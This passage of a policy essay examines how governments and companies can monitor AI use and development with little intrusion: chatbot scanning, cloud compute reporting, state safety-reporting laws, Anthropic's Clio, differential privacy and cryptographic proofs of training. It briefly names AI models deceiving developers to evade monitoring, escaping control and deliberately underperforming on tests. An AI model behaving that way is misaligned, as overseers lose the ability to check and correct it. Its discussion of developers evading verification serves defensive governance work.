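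Scanning also lets the company decide that the police should see a conversation. OpenAI's policy on government requests (2026) requires American authorities to produce a warrant or its equivalent for the contents of conversations, except in emergencies. A subpoena is enough for other account data. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page reports 146 government requests for contents in the first half of 2026, or about 24 a month. In the following quarter, the company made more than 65 referrals a month on its own initiative, which it can do without a judge's permission. Its policy allows it to preserve data for 90 days at the authorities' request, with one extension, but neither the policy nor the April statement gives a retention period for flagged conversations.

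Less is public about Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. In *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, the technology commentator Brinsa (2026) writes that the company voluntarily reported two conversations to the police within six weeks, and that he found no published threshold for either report. One concerned a San Francisco user who had allegedly threatened Anthropic's chief executive. The company may well have been right to report the threat, but it was judging a case involving its own leader, which is a good reason to publish the standard in advance.

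### Whether milder tools widen surveillance

No company could afford to have staff read a billion people's conversations, and customers would leave if it tried. Using software instead removes most of the expense and much of the embarrassment. Critics therefore worry that privacy-preserving tools make surveillance cheap and acceptable, and so lead to surveillance that would not otherwise exist.

The least-restrictive-means rule does little to stop the total amount of surveillance from growing, even if officials obey it every time. Under the trade-off version, when a new tool makes surveillance less intrusive, measures with smaller benefits can start to pass. Janjeva and colleagues noticed a similar gap in British practice, where agencies assess proportionality case by case. They recommend that agencies also track the cumulative intrusion from systems that feed into one another.

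Apple's 2021 plan to look for images of child sexual abuse is the standard example. Each iPhone would have compared photos being uploaded to Apple's cloud storage with digital fingerprints of known abuse images. Apple's staff would have reviewed an account only after it reached a set number of matches. This was less intrusive in several ways than searching everyone's photos on a server, since Apple would have learned nothing about photos that did not match.

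Harold Abelson, Ross Anderson and a dozen other security researchers objected in *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021) that scanning on the device is in effect bulk interception spread across everyone's phones. They were especially concerned that a phone that can search for one list of images can search for another, and they expected enormous pressure from governments to expand the list. They also saw a threat to end-to-end encryption, which prevents anyone except the sender and the recipient from reading a message, because software on the phone can inspect a message before it is encrypted. Apple postponed its scanning plan within weeks of announcing it and abandoned it in December 2022, so nobody learned whether governments would have applied that pressure.

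The European Union has argued over the same issue since 2022, when the European Commission proposed a law on child sexual abuse that included scanning encrypted messages. Opponents call it Chat Control. In November 2025 the Council, which represents the member governments, dropped the explicit obligation to scan all private messages, according to a report quoted in Tsai's *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (2025). Services can still choose to scan messages without end-to-end encryption, which a temporary law from July 2026 allows until April 2028. Google, Meta and Microsoft are among the companies that do.

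The institutions disagree about the permanent law. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) reports that at least nine governments want services to be free to look for known images, new images and grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online to abuse them. The European Parliament would limit searches to known images and specific users. Rudl (2026) reports in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* that the Parliament also insists on a judge's permission.

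Negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out altogether. A document leaked on 1 December 2026 then showed that Ireland, which holds the Council's presidency, had proposed removing the explicit protection for these messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) reports the German Bar Association's warning that this could permit scanning on people's devices. Nearly 600 scientists signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning, according to a campaigner's article, *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026). The negotiators hoped to finish on 8 December, but Reuter considered that far from certain.

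Events in Europe partly support the critics. The Council and the Commission want to make a temporary permission permanent, and a safeguard that seemed settled in the summer was in doubt by December. But surveillance does not always expand, since the Council dropped compulsory scanning and Apple dropped its plan, both after heavy criticism.

Defenders of scanning answer that rejecting a mild tool also harms people. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove abuse images online, regards matching known images as effective, already in use and privacy-preserving. During the EU talks, Spain's representative said that Spanish organisations had found more than 1,000 abuse videos on TikTok. Using software can also spare innocent people from having a human read their data. Janjeva and colleagues suggest that an automated system might intrude somewhat while an agency develops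 it, but later reduce intrusion by helping the agency collect less data and select it better. They add that someone would have to measure whether intrusion actually fell.

How intrusive a tool is depends largely on what would happen without it. Only the recipients read encrypted messages if phones don't scan them, so scanning on the device adds surveillance where there was none. A chatbot company, by contrast, can already search its users' conversations. A tool that shows its staff less of those conversations may therefore replace something more intrusive, so the critics' case is weaker for chatbots.

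However, the charity's defence of image matching does not carry over easily to AI misuse. Software can compare a photo with a list of known images without interpreting it. Someone who wants help with a pathogen writes new sentences each time, so a scanner has to judge what they mean, as it does when it looks for grooming. Dangerous users of this kind are probably also much rarer than people who share abuse images. OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child exploitation in the first half of 2026, hundreds of times its estimated number of referrals over violence in a six-month period. The false-alarm problem is therefore likely to be worst for the catastrophic risks that provide the strongest argument for scanning.

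Legislators could partly meet the critics' objection by writing into law what a scanner may look for and when permission to scan ends. Both limits make a scheme less intrusive without making it worse at its original task, so even the equal-effect version of the rule would require them. But an expiry date works only if the legislature is willing to let the permission lapse, and the EU's temporary law of July 2026 was itself an extension.

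## Reporting totals and summaries instead of contents

Officials can ask for totals and summaries instead of reading people's code or conversations. Cloud providers can report how much computing a customer used, and AI companies can summarise their risk assessments or count what their users ask about. These reports are less intrusive than pervasive monitoring, but they can replace it only if they contain the information officials need.

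### What a cloud provider can tell from its own records

Cloud providers collect a lot of data to bill customers and keep their machines running. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines what a regulator could learn from these records, drawing partly on interviews with six providers.

| Data | Does the provider already collect it? | Can a customer falsify or disguise it? |
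|---|---|---|
| Names, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Much of it |
| Chips rented and hours used | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, at a cost in performance |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some providers do | Partly, at a cost in performance |
| Code, training data and settings | No | – |

Only the last row consists of contents. From the second row, the provider can roughly estimate a training run's size by multiplying the number of chips by each chip's top speed, the time the customer had them, and the share of that speed the job probably reached. For example, 50,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40% of that speed for 60 days, perform about 10²⁶ operations. The estimate is an upper limit for any single job, because the customer may have divided the chips among several.

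Identifying the kind of job takes more inference. According to Heim and colleagues, a frontier training run keeps tens of thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate. The chips exchange data in regular patterns and have little contact with the internet. A public chatbot, by contrast, constantly receives questions and sends answers.

Software can learn to recognise such patterns. Heim and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which software distinguished ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy, after training on records from more than 3,000 jobs. They give several reasons why it might do worse in a commercial data centre. Researchers in this field used only a few hardware set-ups and mostly ran the jobs themselves, so the jobs were probably more uniform than real ones. Even a 5% error rate might be too high if each error means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. Distinguishing types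 of AI model is also a different task from distinguishing a frontier training run from a climate simulation.

The errors would still do less damage than those of a chatbot scanner, because a provider can first exclude customers whose jobs are too small to matter. If 100 customers rent enough chips to train a frontier model, a 5% error rate means about five mistakes, and the provider can resolve most of them by asking the customers. Heim and colleagues propose such a process, in which large customers would declare what they are doing, software would check the declarations, and staff would follow up on doubtful cases.

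A dishonest customer could disguise a training run as another type of job, for instance by using the chips less efficiently, but would have to pay for the wasted computing. The total amount of compute is much harder to disguise because the provider knows how many chips it rented out and for how long. That makes the total a safer basis for a legal duty than the type of job.

Customers could also split a run among several providers so that none of them sees a total above the reporting threshold. In 2024, Heim and colleagues thought this would be very difficult. The threshold in American policy was then 10²⁶ operations, slightly more than the largest existing models had used, and they expected the next generation to need about ten times as much. Hiding a run of that size would have required more than ten large providers. But a developer training a model just over the threshold would need only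 two. Providers could catch some of these cases by tracking how fast a customer uses compute as well as how much, and by sharing information with each other.

Some developers don't rent their chips. Google, for example, trains its models in its own data centres, so it would be reporting on itself. Heim and colleagues suggest whistleblower schemes and direct inspections for such cases. Billing records also cannot show which data a model was trained on, or whether anybody ran a required safety test. At present, a provider can check those things only by looking at the customer's code and data.

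### The Commerce Department's proposed rule

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed to make some cloud reporting compulsory, as President Biden's executive order on AI had required three months earlier. Under the draft described in *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), an American provider would have had to report when it knew that a foreign customer was training a large AI model with possible malicious uses. The report would have disclosed the customer's identity, including name, address, means of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers and internet addresses, but not the contents of the customer's work.

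Whether a provider had to report a run would have depended on the model's capabilities as well as its size. The model needed capabilities that could assist malicious cyber activity, which the draft defined broadly enough to include generating misinformation and tricking people into revealing passwords. The draft let the Secretary of Commerce decide how to determine whether a model had such capabilities. Lu points out that a provider might have to examine the model or its training data, but many customers encrypt both.

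Commerce had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and Lu still called the rule a draft that autumn. An order from Trump's first term had separately called for identity checks on foreign cloud customers. The revocation therefore removed the basis for the training reports, but not necessarily for the identity checks.

### Lu's constitutional argument

Lu, a recent Stanford law graduate, uses the draft to work out what the US Constitution would let the government demand. She thinks the government could probably require providers to report facts they already record. Making them judge what a model can do or break their customers' encryption would raise constitutional problems.

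The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches by the government. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court held that the amendment does not protect the telephone numbers people dial, because callers give them to the phone company, which records them for its own business. Lu expects courts to treat compute purchases and usage logs the same way.

The case for protecting contents is stronger, especially if the customer has encrypted them. Lu compares encryption to locking a briefcase, and notes that the Court has become more protective of digital data, for instance by requiring a warrant to search an arrested person's phone. The legal scholar Orin Kerr, however, argued in 2001 that encrypting a message is more like translating it, which the Fourth Amendment has never protected. Courts have not yet settled the question for data in the cloud.

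The amendment restrains only the government, so it also matters whether a provider is searching on the government's behalf. Several appeals courts have held that internet companies do not act for the government when they scan files for images of child sexual abuse, because the law requires them to report what they find but not to search. Lu thinks the Commerce draft would have complied with the amendment for the same reason, since it covered only training runs that a provider knew about. A law that ordered providers to look inside training runs might turn them into government agents, since they are not known to look inside them for their own purposes. However, limiting the duty to what providers know gives them a reason to avoid learning more.

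Providers could use their terms of service to ask customers to consent to searches, but courts disagree about whether such consent counts. Amazon, Microsoft and Google also tell their cloud customers that they keep control of their data, which would make it harder to argue that the customers had agreed to a search.

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the government can require a business to disclose facts if they are uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome to provide. Lu expects that a report of how many chips a customer used, and for how long, would meet this test. An opinion on whether a model could help a hacker might not meet it, because a provider would have to guess at the model's purpose and abilities, often without being able to see the model.

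Lu's boldest claim is that the government would be compelling speech if it forced a provider to write software that defeats its own encryption. Courts have treated encryption code as a form of expression, and the big cloud companies promise that they cannot see data their customers have protected. Building a backdoor would contradict that promise. A court that agreed would apply strict scrutiny, and Lu thinks a backdoor into everyone's data would fail that test. Lu's reasons are that only a small part of the data could concern dangerous models and that a determined wrongdoer could add his own encryption.

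The precedents for this are fairly weak. Lu relies on two appeals-court decisions about encryption code, one of which the court later withdrew. Both concerned academics who wanted to publish code, whereas cloud providers would be objecting to writing it. Courts also distinguish code that expresses ideas from code that only performs a function, and some commentators argue that the government can compel the second kind. Apple raised the issue in 2016, when the FBI wanted help unlocking a gunman's iPhone, but the FBI got into the phone another way before the courts resolved the question.

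Lu answers that encryption has a practical function and also expresses the provider's views on privacy. That reasoning is far too broad, because it would let a carmaker that advertised its cars as the fastest on the road object on free-speech grounds to fitting a speed limiter.

This weakness matters because strict scrutiny is the part of Lu's case that would impose the least-restrictive-means rule. Her Fourth Amendment argument is stronger but would achieve less. It might force officials to get a warrant before reading contents, but the Supreme Court has refused, in *Quon* and earlier cases, to require the least intrusive search.

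Lu recommends that legislators ask only for transaction records and objectively defined compute figures, and limit which companies have to report. She also favours technology that shows regulators only whether a customer is complying, such as chips that record how much computing a job used and where. She concedes that the scheme will be less useful to regulators if they receive less information, and that easily measured quantities may not be the best indicators of danger.

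### What developers must tell three American states

California, New York and Illinois require developers to report on their own models, mostly in summary form. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) came first, and the other two states based their laws on it. The California law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

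When one of these large developers releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk that the model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve specified conduct, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Every three months the company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. The company can redact trade secrets and security details from what it publishes, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the unredacted text for five years.

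Developers must report each "critical safety incident" separately. These incidents include a catastrophe and a loss of control that injures or kills someone. A model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring also counts, if this happens outside a test and materially increases catastrophic risk. If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

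The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use nearly the same definitions. New York's governor signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Illinois law followed in July and was the first in the country to require yearly independent audits, as Dougherty (2026) reported for Capitol News Illinois.

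| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Summaries of internal-use risk | Normally every three months | Normally every three months | Normally every three months |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| First aggregate report by officials | January 2027 | January 2028 | January 2029 |

Officials receive the individual incident reports, but public-records laws do not entitle anyone else to see them. Each state must produce a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated" information about the incidents. California's goes to the legislature and the governor, according to the law's text on the legal site Counsel Stack. None of the yearly reports had come due by early December 2026.

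The yearly reports may contain very little. Few companies train models of this size, and the definition of an incident is so narrow that a state might have one to report, or none. If officials described a single incident in any detail, readers could probably guess which company was responsible. Leaving out the details would protect the company but also remove most of what other developers could learn.

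The risk summaries have a different weakness because the companies that write them, like Sergeant Quon, have an incentive to misreport. All three laws forbid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. In New York, a large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for any later one.

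Illinois will also require each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year and give the auditor access to the unredacted documents. The developer can require the auditor to work on its premises and can restrict note-taking. It then publishes a redacted version of the audit report. The public can have more confidence in a summary if someone independent has read the full documents, so limited intrusion by one auditor can make wider intrusion unnecessary. But the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's transparency rules, including its own published safety framework, which is a narrower question than whether the model is safe.

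The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three laws, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules. This is a reasonable argument for starting with summaries, but they do not replace testing a model.

### How Clio summarises conversations

A chatbot company has far more material to summarise than a state with one or two incidents. Anthropic built a system called Clio to study how people use Claude without having its researchers read individual conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) described it in *Clio*. It works in four steps:

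1. A language model reads each conversation and notes what the user wanted, leaving out names and other private details.
2. Software turns each of these notes into a list of numbers, so that notes with similar meanings get similar numbers, and sorts them into clusters.
3. Clio discards clusters that contain too few users or conversations. A language model writes a title and a short description for each of the others, again without private details.
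4. A language model checks the descriptions and removes any that might identify someone. Clio arranges the remaining clusters in a hierarchy, from broad subjects to narrow ones.

Clio still processes the contents of every conversation in its sample, as software does when a company scans for dangerous users. But Clio shows staff a heading such as "debugging web applications" and the share of conversations under it, whereas a scan gives them a particular person's conversation to read.

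To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues had a language model write 19,476 conversations on known topics. Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy, compared with about 5% for random guessing. They also graded the text at each stage for private information and found almost none in the final descriptions. These are good results, although real conversations are probably messier than ones written by a language model.

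Anthropic has used Clio for safety as well as research. It revealed a network of accounts using similar prompts to produce search-engine spam, a pattern that is hard to spot in any one conversation. It also showed that Anthropic's misuse detectors were wrongly flagging some users, including job seekers who had pasted in their CVs and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing combat. In 2025 Anthropic used Clio to study which occupations' tasks people bring to Claude and how often they seek emotional support from it.

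In safety work, however, a small number of authorised staff can trace a suspicious Clio cluster back to the accounts in it. This is sensible if the cluster is a spam network, but it makes users' privacy depend partly on Anthropic's internal rules. Outsiders who see only the published totals cannot tell how often staff trace clusters to accounts.

### Differential privacy and the lone attacker

Clio's safeguards are practical and come with no mathematical guarantee. Even a minimum cluster size can reveal information. If a cluster appears only when it has at least 1,000 users, someone who already knows about 999 of them learns from its appearance that there is at least one more.

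Differential privacy, introduced by Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and colleagues (2006) in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, does provide a guarantee. A procedure M that turns a dataset into a published result is ε-differentially private if

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

for every set S of possible results and every pair of datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data. In other words, adding or removing any one person can change the probability of any published result by at most a factor of e^ε. A smaller ε gives more privacy. At ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.1, so the result reveals almost nothing about whether a given person was in the data.

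The usual way to do this is to add random noise. If each person can change a count by at most one, adding noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε is enough. At ε = 0.1 the published count is off by 10 on average, which hardly matters if the true count is 40,000 but makes a count of one meaningless. Every further release from the same data weakens the guarantee, because the values of ε add up. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen, Ghazi and colleagues, 2025) showed that a system similar to Clio can offer this kind of guarantee.

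Differential privacy protects a lone attacker as well as everyone else. Suppose officials want an alarm that goes off when one person is using a chatbot to plan an attack, and they can tolerate a 0.1% chance of a false alarm. If the alarm is differentially private with ε = 1, the attacker's presence can raise its chance of going off to at most e × 0.1%, or about 0.27%, so it would almost certainly miss the attacker. Catching the attacker 90% of the time would require e^ε to be at least 900, and therefore ε to be at least 6.8. One person's data could then make a result 900 times more likely, which is very weak privacy protection. Better software would not help, because any alarm that reliably reacts to one person must reveal something about that person.

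A minimum cluster size has a similar effect. Suppose a company suppresses every cluster with fewer than 1,000 accounts. In the earlier invented example, 1,000 of a chatbot's billion users were dangerous. If they all asked for the same thing in similar words, their cluster would just reach the minimum. If half wanted help with pathogens and half with power networks, both clusters would be too small to report. An attacker who asked careful, ordinary-sounding questions might instead be grouped with 200,000 biology students, and an accurate description of that cluster would not mention him.

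The company could lower the minimum to ten accounts, or to one. It would find more attackers, but it would also expose more people with rare illnesses or unusual research interests, because cluster size does not distinguish them from attackers.

### Which safety goals totals can serve

Totals are enough when officials only need to know a total. A regulator who needs to know whether a rented cluster performed more than 10²⁶ operations can learn this from chip-hours, and would gain little by reading the code. Officials can also use counts to learn whether attempts at a common kind of misuse are rising, or how many innocent people a company's detectors flag. On these questions, even the equal-effect version of the least-restrictive-means rule would forbid officials from demanding contents.

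A company can also act on a total without identifying anyone. If Clio showed that thousands of users were asking how to get around the checks that laboratories make before selling DNA, Anthropic could train Claude to refuse such requests from everyone.

Totals are much weaker evidence of what a model can do. The amount of compute can help identify which models deserve attention, and a developer's summary reports what the developer says it found. But someone still has to test the model, and a small model trained on dangerous data may never reach a compute threshold.

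Totals can't replace examining individual conversations when the aim is to find a single dangerous user, so under the equal-effect version they would not count as an alternative. Under the trade-off version, scanning individual conversations would still have to catch enough attackers to justify the intrusion on everyone else. Some scanning may well be justified where one successful attack could be catastrophic, but a company has less need to find people who ask for dangerous help if it can prevent the model from giving it.

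## Proving how a model was trained without revealing it

Suppose two rival governments agree not to train any AI model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Each will want evidence that the other is complying. Inspectors could read the training code, data and model weights, but anyone who has those files can copy the model or build on it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* calls this problem the "transparency-security tradeoff". A company faces a similar problem if it doubts that its regulator can keep a secret. Computer scientists call the side that makes a claim the prover and the side that checks it the verifier. Here the prover has to show that its account of a training run is true without revealing the model.

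### Commitments and training records

The prover starts by making a commitment. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) describes this as a short string that ties someone to a piece of data without revealing it. The prover puts a file through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a string of fixed length, and gives the verifier the string. Changing one number in the file would change the string completely, and nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same string. If the prover later produces the file, the verifier can hash it and check that the strings match. The prover usually adds random digits to the file before hashing it, so that nobody can identify the file by hashing guesses.

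The prover can also reveal a small part of a large file. It builds a Merkle tree by splitting the file into pieces, hashing each piece, and repeatedly hashing the results in pairs until one string is left. With a million pieces, the prover can show that one of them belongs to the file by supplying about 20 other hashes, and the verifier learns nothing about the remaining pieces.

Before training begins, the prover commits to the training data, the code and the starting weights. During training, it regularly saves a copy of the weights (a checkpoint) and commits to that too. The checkpoints divide the run into segments. Anyone who has one checkpoint, the code and the next portion of data can re-run that segment and check whether it produces the next checkpoint. The compute used in the run can also be calculated from the record, because it follows from the amount of data and the model's architecture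 (the layout of its calculations).

The verifier must also check that the starting weights were random. Otherwise a developer could train a model in secret for six months, present the result as the starting weights, and declare only the final week of training.

Re-runs do not always match exactly, because chips round their results and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang report that forcing a fixed order slows the training of a model with 7 billion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights) by 1.6% to 8.2%. Storage is a smaller problem. A checkpoint of a model with 405 billion parameters takes about 810 gigabytes, so 100 of them need 81 terabytes, which is modest for a company that trains such models.

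### Checking a random sample

Re-running every segment would cost as much as the original training, so the verifier checks a random sample. If a fraction f of the segments are false, a single check misses the fraud with probability 1 − f, and s independent checks all miss it with probability (1 − f)^s. The chance of catching the cheat is therefore

1 − (1 − f)^s

If 1% of the segments are false, 300 random checks will find at least one about 95% of the time, since 0.99^300 is about 0.05. This rate does not depend on the length of the run, so in a run of a million segments, the verifier needs to repeat only 0.03% of the work. The prover must commit to the whole record before the verifier chooses the sample. Otherwise, the prover could make only the chosen segments genuine.

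| Share of segments that are false | Chance that 300 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Almost 100% | 29 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 26% | About 3,000 |

A cheating developer can weaken this method by falsifying very few segments. It could train honestly for most of the declared run and then, in one false segment, swap in weights from a much larger secret run. If that is one segment in a million, 300 random checks have a 0.03% chance of finding it. A sensible verifier would therefore also compare every checkpoint with the one before and re-run any segment in which the weights moved unusually far. To avoid a visible jump, the developer would have to spread the change over many segments, which would make random checks more likely to find a false one.

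A developer might also design code and data to fool partial re-runs, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists detecting them as an unsolved problem. Baker, Kulp and colleagues also doubt that such methods can enforce a rule on every item of training data, although a rule on 90% of the data would be feasible. Sampling is therefore better suited to limiting the size of a run than to banning a few dangerous documents, which a developer could slip into a single segment.

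### A building that releases only a yes or no

Whoever re-runs a segment needs the actual weights and data. Harack and colleagues propose that the two sides jointly build and guard a neutral data centre for this purpose. A check would go roughly as follows:

1. The prover's own data centre sends out commitments while it trains the model.
2. The verifier picks the segments it wants to check.
3. The prover sends the files for those segments, encrypted, to the neutral data centre, where computers confirm that they match the commitments.
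4. The computers re-run the segments and report whether the results match. Nothing else leaves the building.

A yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit. Three hundred answers therefore reveal at most 300 bits, or about 38 bytes, compared with the 810 billion bytes of a large model's weights. The verifier could also send in tests that the prover never sees, such as questions about making pathogens, and learn whether the model passed.

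Software in the building reads everything, as it does when a chatbot company scans conversations. But a flagged conversation goes to a human reviewer, whereas a failed re-run produces only a "no". That "no" might result from fraud, a faulty chip or a mislabelled file. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier should first ask for clarification, then investigate the specific problem, and only then demand more intrusive measures. This order is consistent with the least-restrictive-means rule.

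Building such a place would be hard. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". Both sides would have to be sure that none of its hardware had a hidden channel to the outside, but according to Harack and colleagues, nobody can check the full structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. The building would also contain both countries' most valuable AI secrets, making it an obvious target for spies.

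In July 2025 Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules on what happens inside data centres, but could do so after five years of serious effort. Elsewhere they write of "a few years". Both estimates assume political will and count from when governments start work. The UN Scientific Advisory Board found much less agreement about the related idea of building verification into hardware, with experts' estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

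States in a hurry could accept more intrusive checks. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical inspections can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. If governments put off researching that technology until a crisis, they may truthfully say that no less intrusive measure is available, but only because they didn't develop one earlier.

### How a zero-knowledge proof works

A zero-knowledge proof would make the neutral building unnecessary for this purpose, because the weights would never leave the prover's machines. The verifier would receive only a proof of the result, which it could check quickly. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains the main components.

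The prover rewrites the calculation as a very large set of equations between whole numbers, then commits to the weights and every intermediate result. AI models mostly multiply tables of numbers, and each entry in the resulting table is a long sum of products. The verifier cannot add up these sums because it cannot see the numbers.

A method called sumcheck reduces a claim about a sum of 2ⁿ terms to n short rounds, so a billion terms need only about 30. In each round, the prover sends a low-degree polynomial and the verifier replies with a random number. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at only a few points, so a false one will almost certainly differ from the true one at the random number, and the prover then has to defend another false claim in the next round. At the end, the verifier compares one value with the commitments. For steps that are not sums, the prover shows that each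 input-output pair appears in an agreed table. Random masks hide the values that the verifier would otherwise see.

Such proofs are slow to produce because the prover must account for every intermediate result, and because AI chips are designed for short, approximate numbers while proofs need exact and usually longer ones. Xia and colleagues report that proving a single step of fine-tuning (training a finished model a little further) takes about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total for a model with 7 billion parameters.

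### What the proofs cost now

Proof overhead has fallen fastest for inference, the use of a finished model. In 2024, the zkLLM system needed almost 15 minutes to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which handles a model with about 400 billion parameters and hides the weights. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) puts its overhead at 70 to 95 times, relative to running the model. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) presents a system with an overhead of 41 to 50 times.

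| System | What the proof covers | Time to produce it |
|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | One token (a word or part of a word) that follows a text of 1,024 tokens | About 9 seconds |
| Sable | A sequence of 4,096 tokens from a model with 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds |
| VeriLoRA | One fine-tuning step, with 3 to 13 billion parameters | 122 to 249 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | Main parts of a test of a finished model with 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds |

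Both inference systems have limits. By default, FlashProve checks only one token per proof. An optional setting covers a whole reply but applies a looser standard. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg calculates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights, so the system is suitable only for models whose weights are already public. The company must also serve a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, which makes it slightly less accurate.

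Weaker checks can be much faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that commits to a model's calculation in 5.8 milliseconds, whereas zkLLM takes 388 seconds to prove it. The verifier then examines a sample of the intermediate values. But these proofs can include some of the model's weights, so the prover gives up some secrecy to save time.

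Training is much harder to prove. Baker and colleagues estimated in July 2025 that zero-knowledge proofs would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000, and noted that the proofs would not hide the model's architecture, as Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report. A $100 million training run would then cost $50 trillion. VeriLoRA takes about 1,000 times as long as the fine-tuning step it proves, which would imply $100 billion for the same run. The true figure would probably be higher, because VeriLoRA covers a low-compute kind of fine-tuning that changes only a small add-on to the model. The fine-tuning system in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) needs 17 to 31 seconds per step, and a laptop can check its final proof in under a fifth of a second.

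Proofs would cost far less if the prover had to prove only a random sample of the training steps. Suppose the run has a million steps and the verifier asks for proofs of 300. If proving a step costs 500,000 times as much as running it, the proofs would cost 150 times as much as the training. If it costs 1,000 times as much, the proofs would cost 30% as much as the training, or $30 million, which a government might well pay to avoid showing a rival its best model.

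Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues published a plan of this kind in June 2026. The developer would commit to its intermediate results as it trains the model, and answer random challenges with zero-knowledge proofs. Because a developer could still invent a consistent record of a run that never happened on the declared machines, the plan adds devices that record a fingerprint of the data passing between computers. The authors estimate that training would cost 2% to 10% more and that a working prototype would take about three years. Nobody has measured these figures, and they leave out the cost of producing the proofs. The plan does not yet cover two methods that many leading models now rely on: mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the model for each token, and reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results.

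Architecture is still the hardest part of a model to keep secret. The equations in a proof normally follow the model's structure, so a verifier who knows the equations knows the structure. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose avoiding this with a general-purpose proof program that takes the architecture as a secret input. Existing systems are less ambitious. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes an inference system that hides weights and prompts but leaves hiding across architectures for later.

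Developers could also prove something about the finished model instead of its training. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) still consider it "prohibitively expensive" to prove a full training run. In their scheme, the developer commits to a model before the auditor chooses test questions, so the developer cannot train the model to do well on them. The developer then proves how the model scored, revealing the model's architecture but not its weights.

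Proof of a model's test score would be enough for a rule that no model may score above some level on a test of pathogen knowledge, provided the model does not deliberately underperform. It would not be enough for a limit on training compute, because a score does not show how much compute was used. What developers must spend to prove compliance without revealing the model therefore depends partly on how legislators write the rule. If developers can prove at a reasonable price that they have met a limit, that limit is less intrusive than one that requires an inspector, even if the two reduce risk equally.

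### Runs that nobody declared

A valid proof shows only that a declared run happened as described. A developer could prove a run of 10²⁵ operations and carry out an undeclared run of 10²⁷ in another building. Better cryptography cannot solve this, because the developer has made no commitment about the second run.

A verifier can detect a hidden run on chips it knows about by counting chip-hours. Suppose a data centre runs 100,000 chips for 90 days, or 216 million chip-hours. If each chip averages 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a prohibited run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours. If the verifier confirms that declared jobs used 200 million, the remaining 16 million are too few for such a run. But five such data centres would together have 80 million chip-hours unaccounted for, which is enough. Scher and Thiergart expect a determined cheat to spread a run over many sites, so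 the verifier has to add up the unaccounted chip-hours across all of them.

Cheating is harder to catch in a data centre the verifier doesn't know about. Baker and colleagues point out that a cheat will choose the method least likely to fail, so a verification scheme is only about as good as its weakest part. If the verifier has a 95% chance of catching a false record but only a 20% chance of finding a secret data centre, the cheat will build the data centre.

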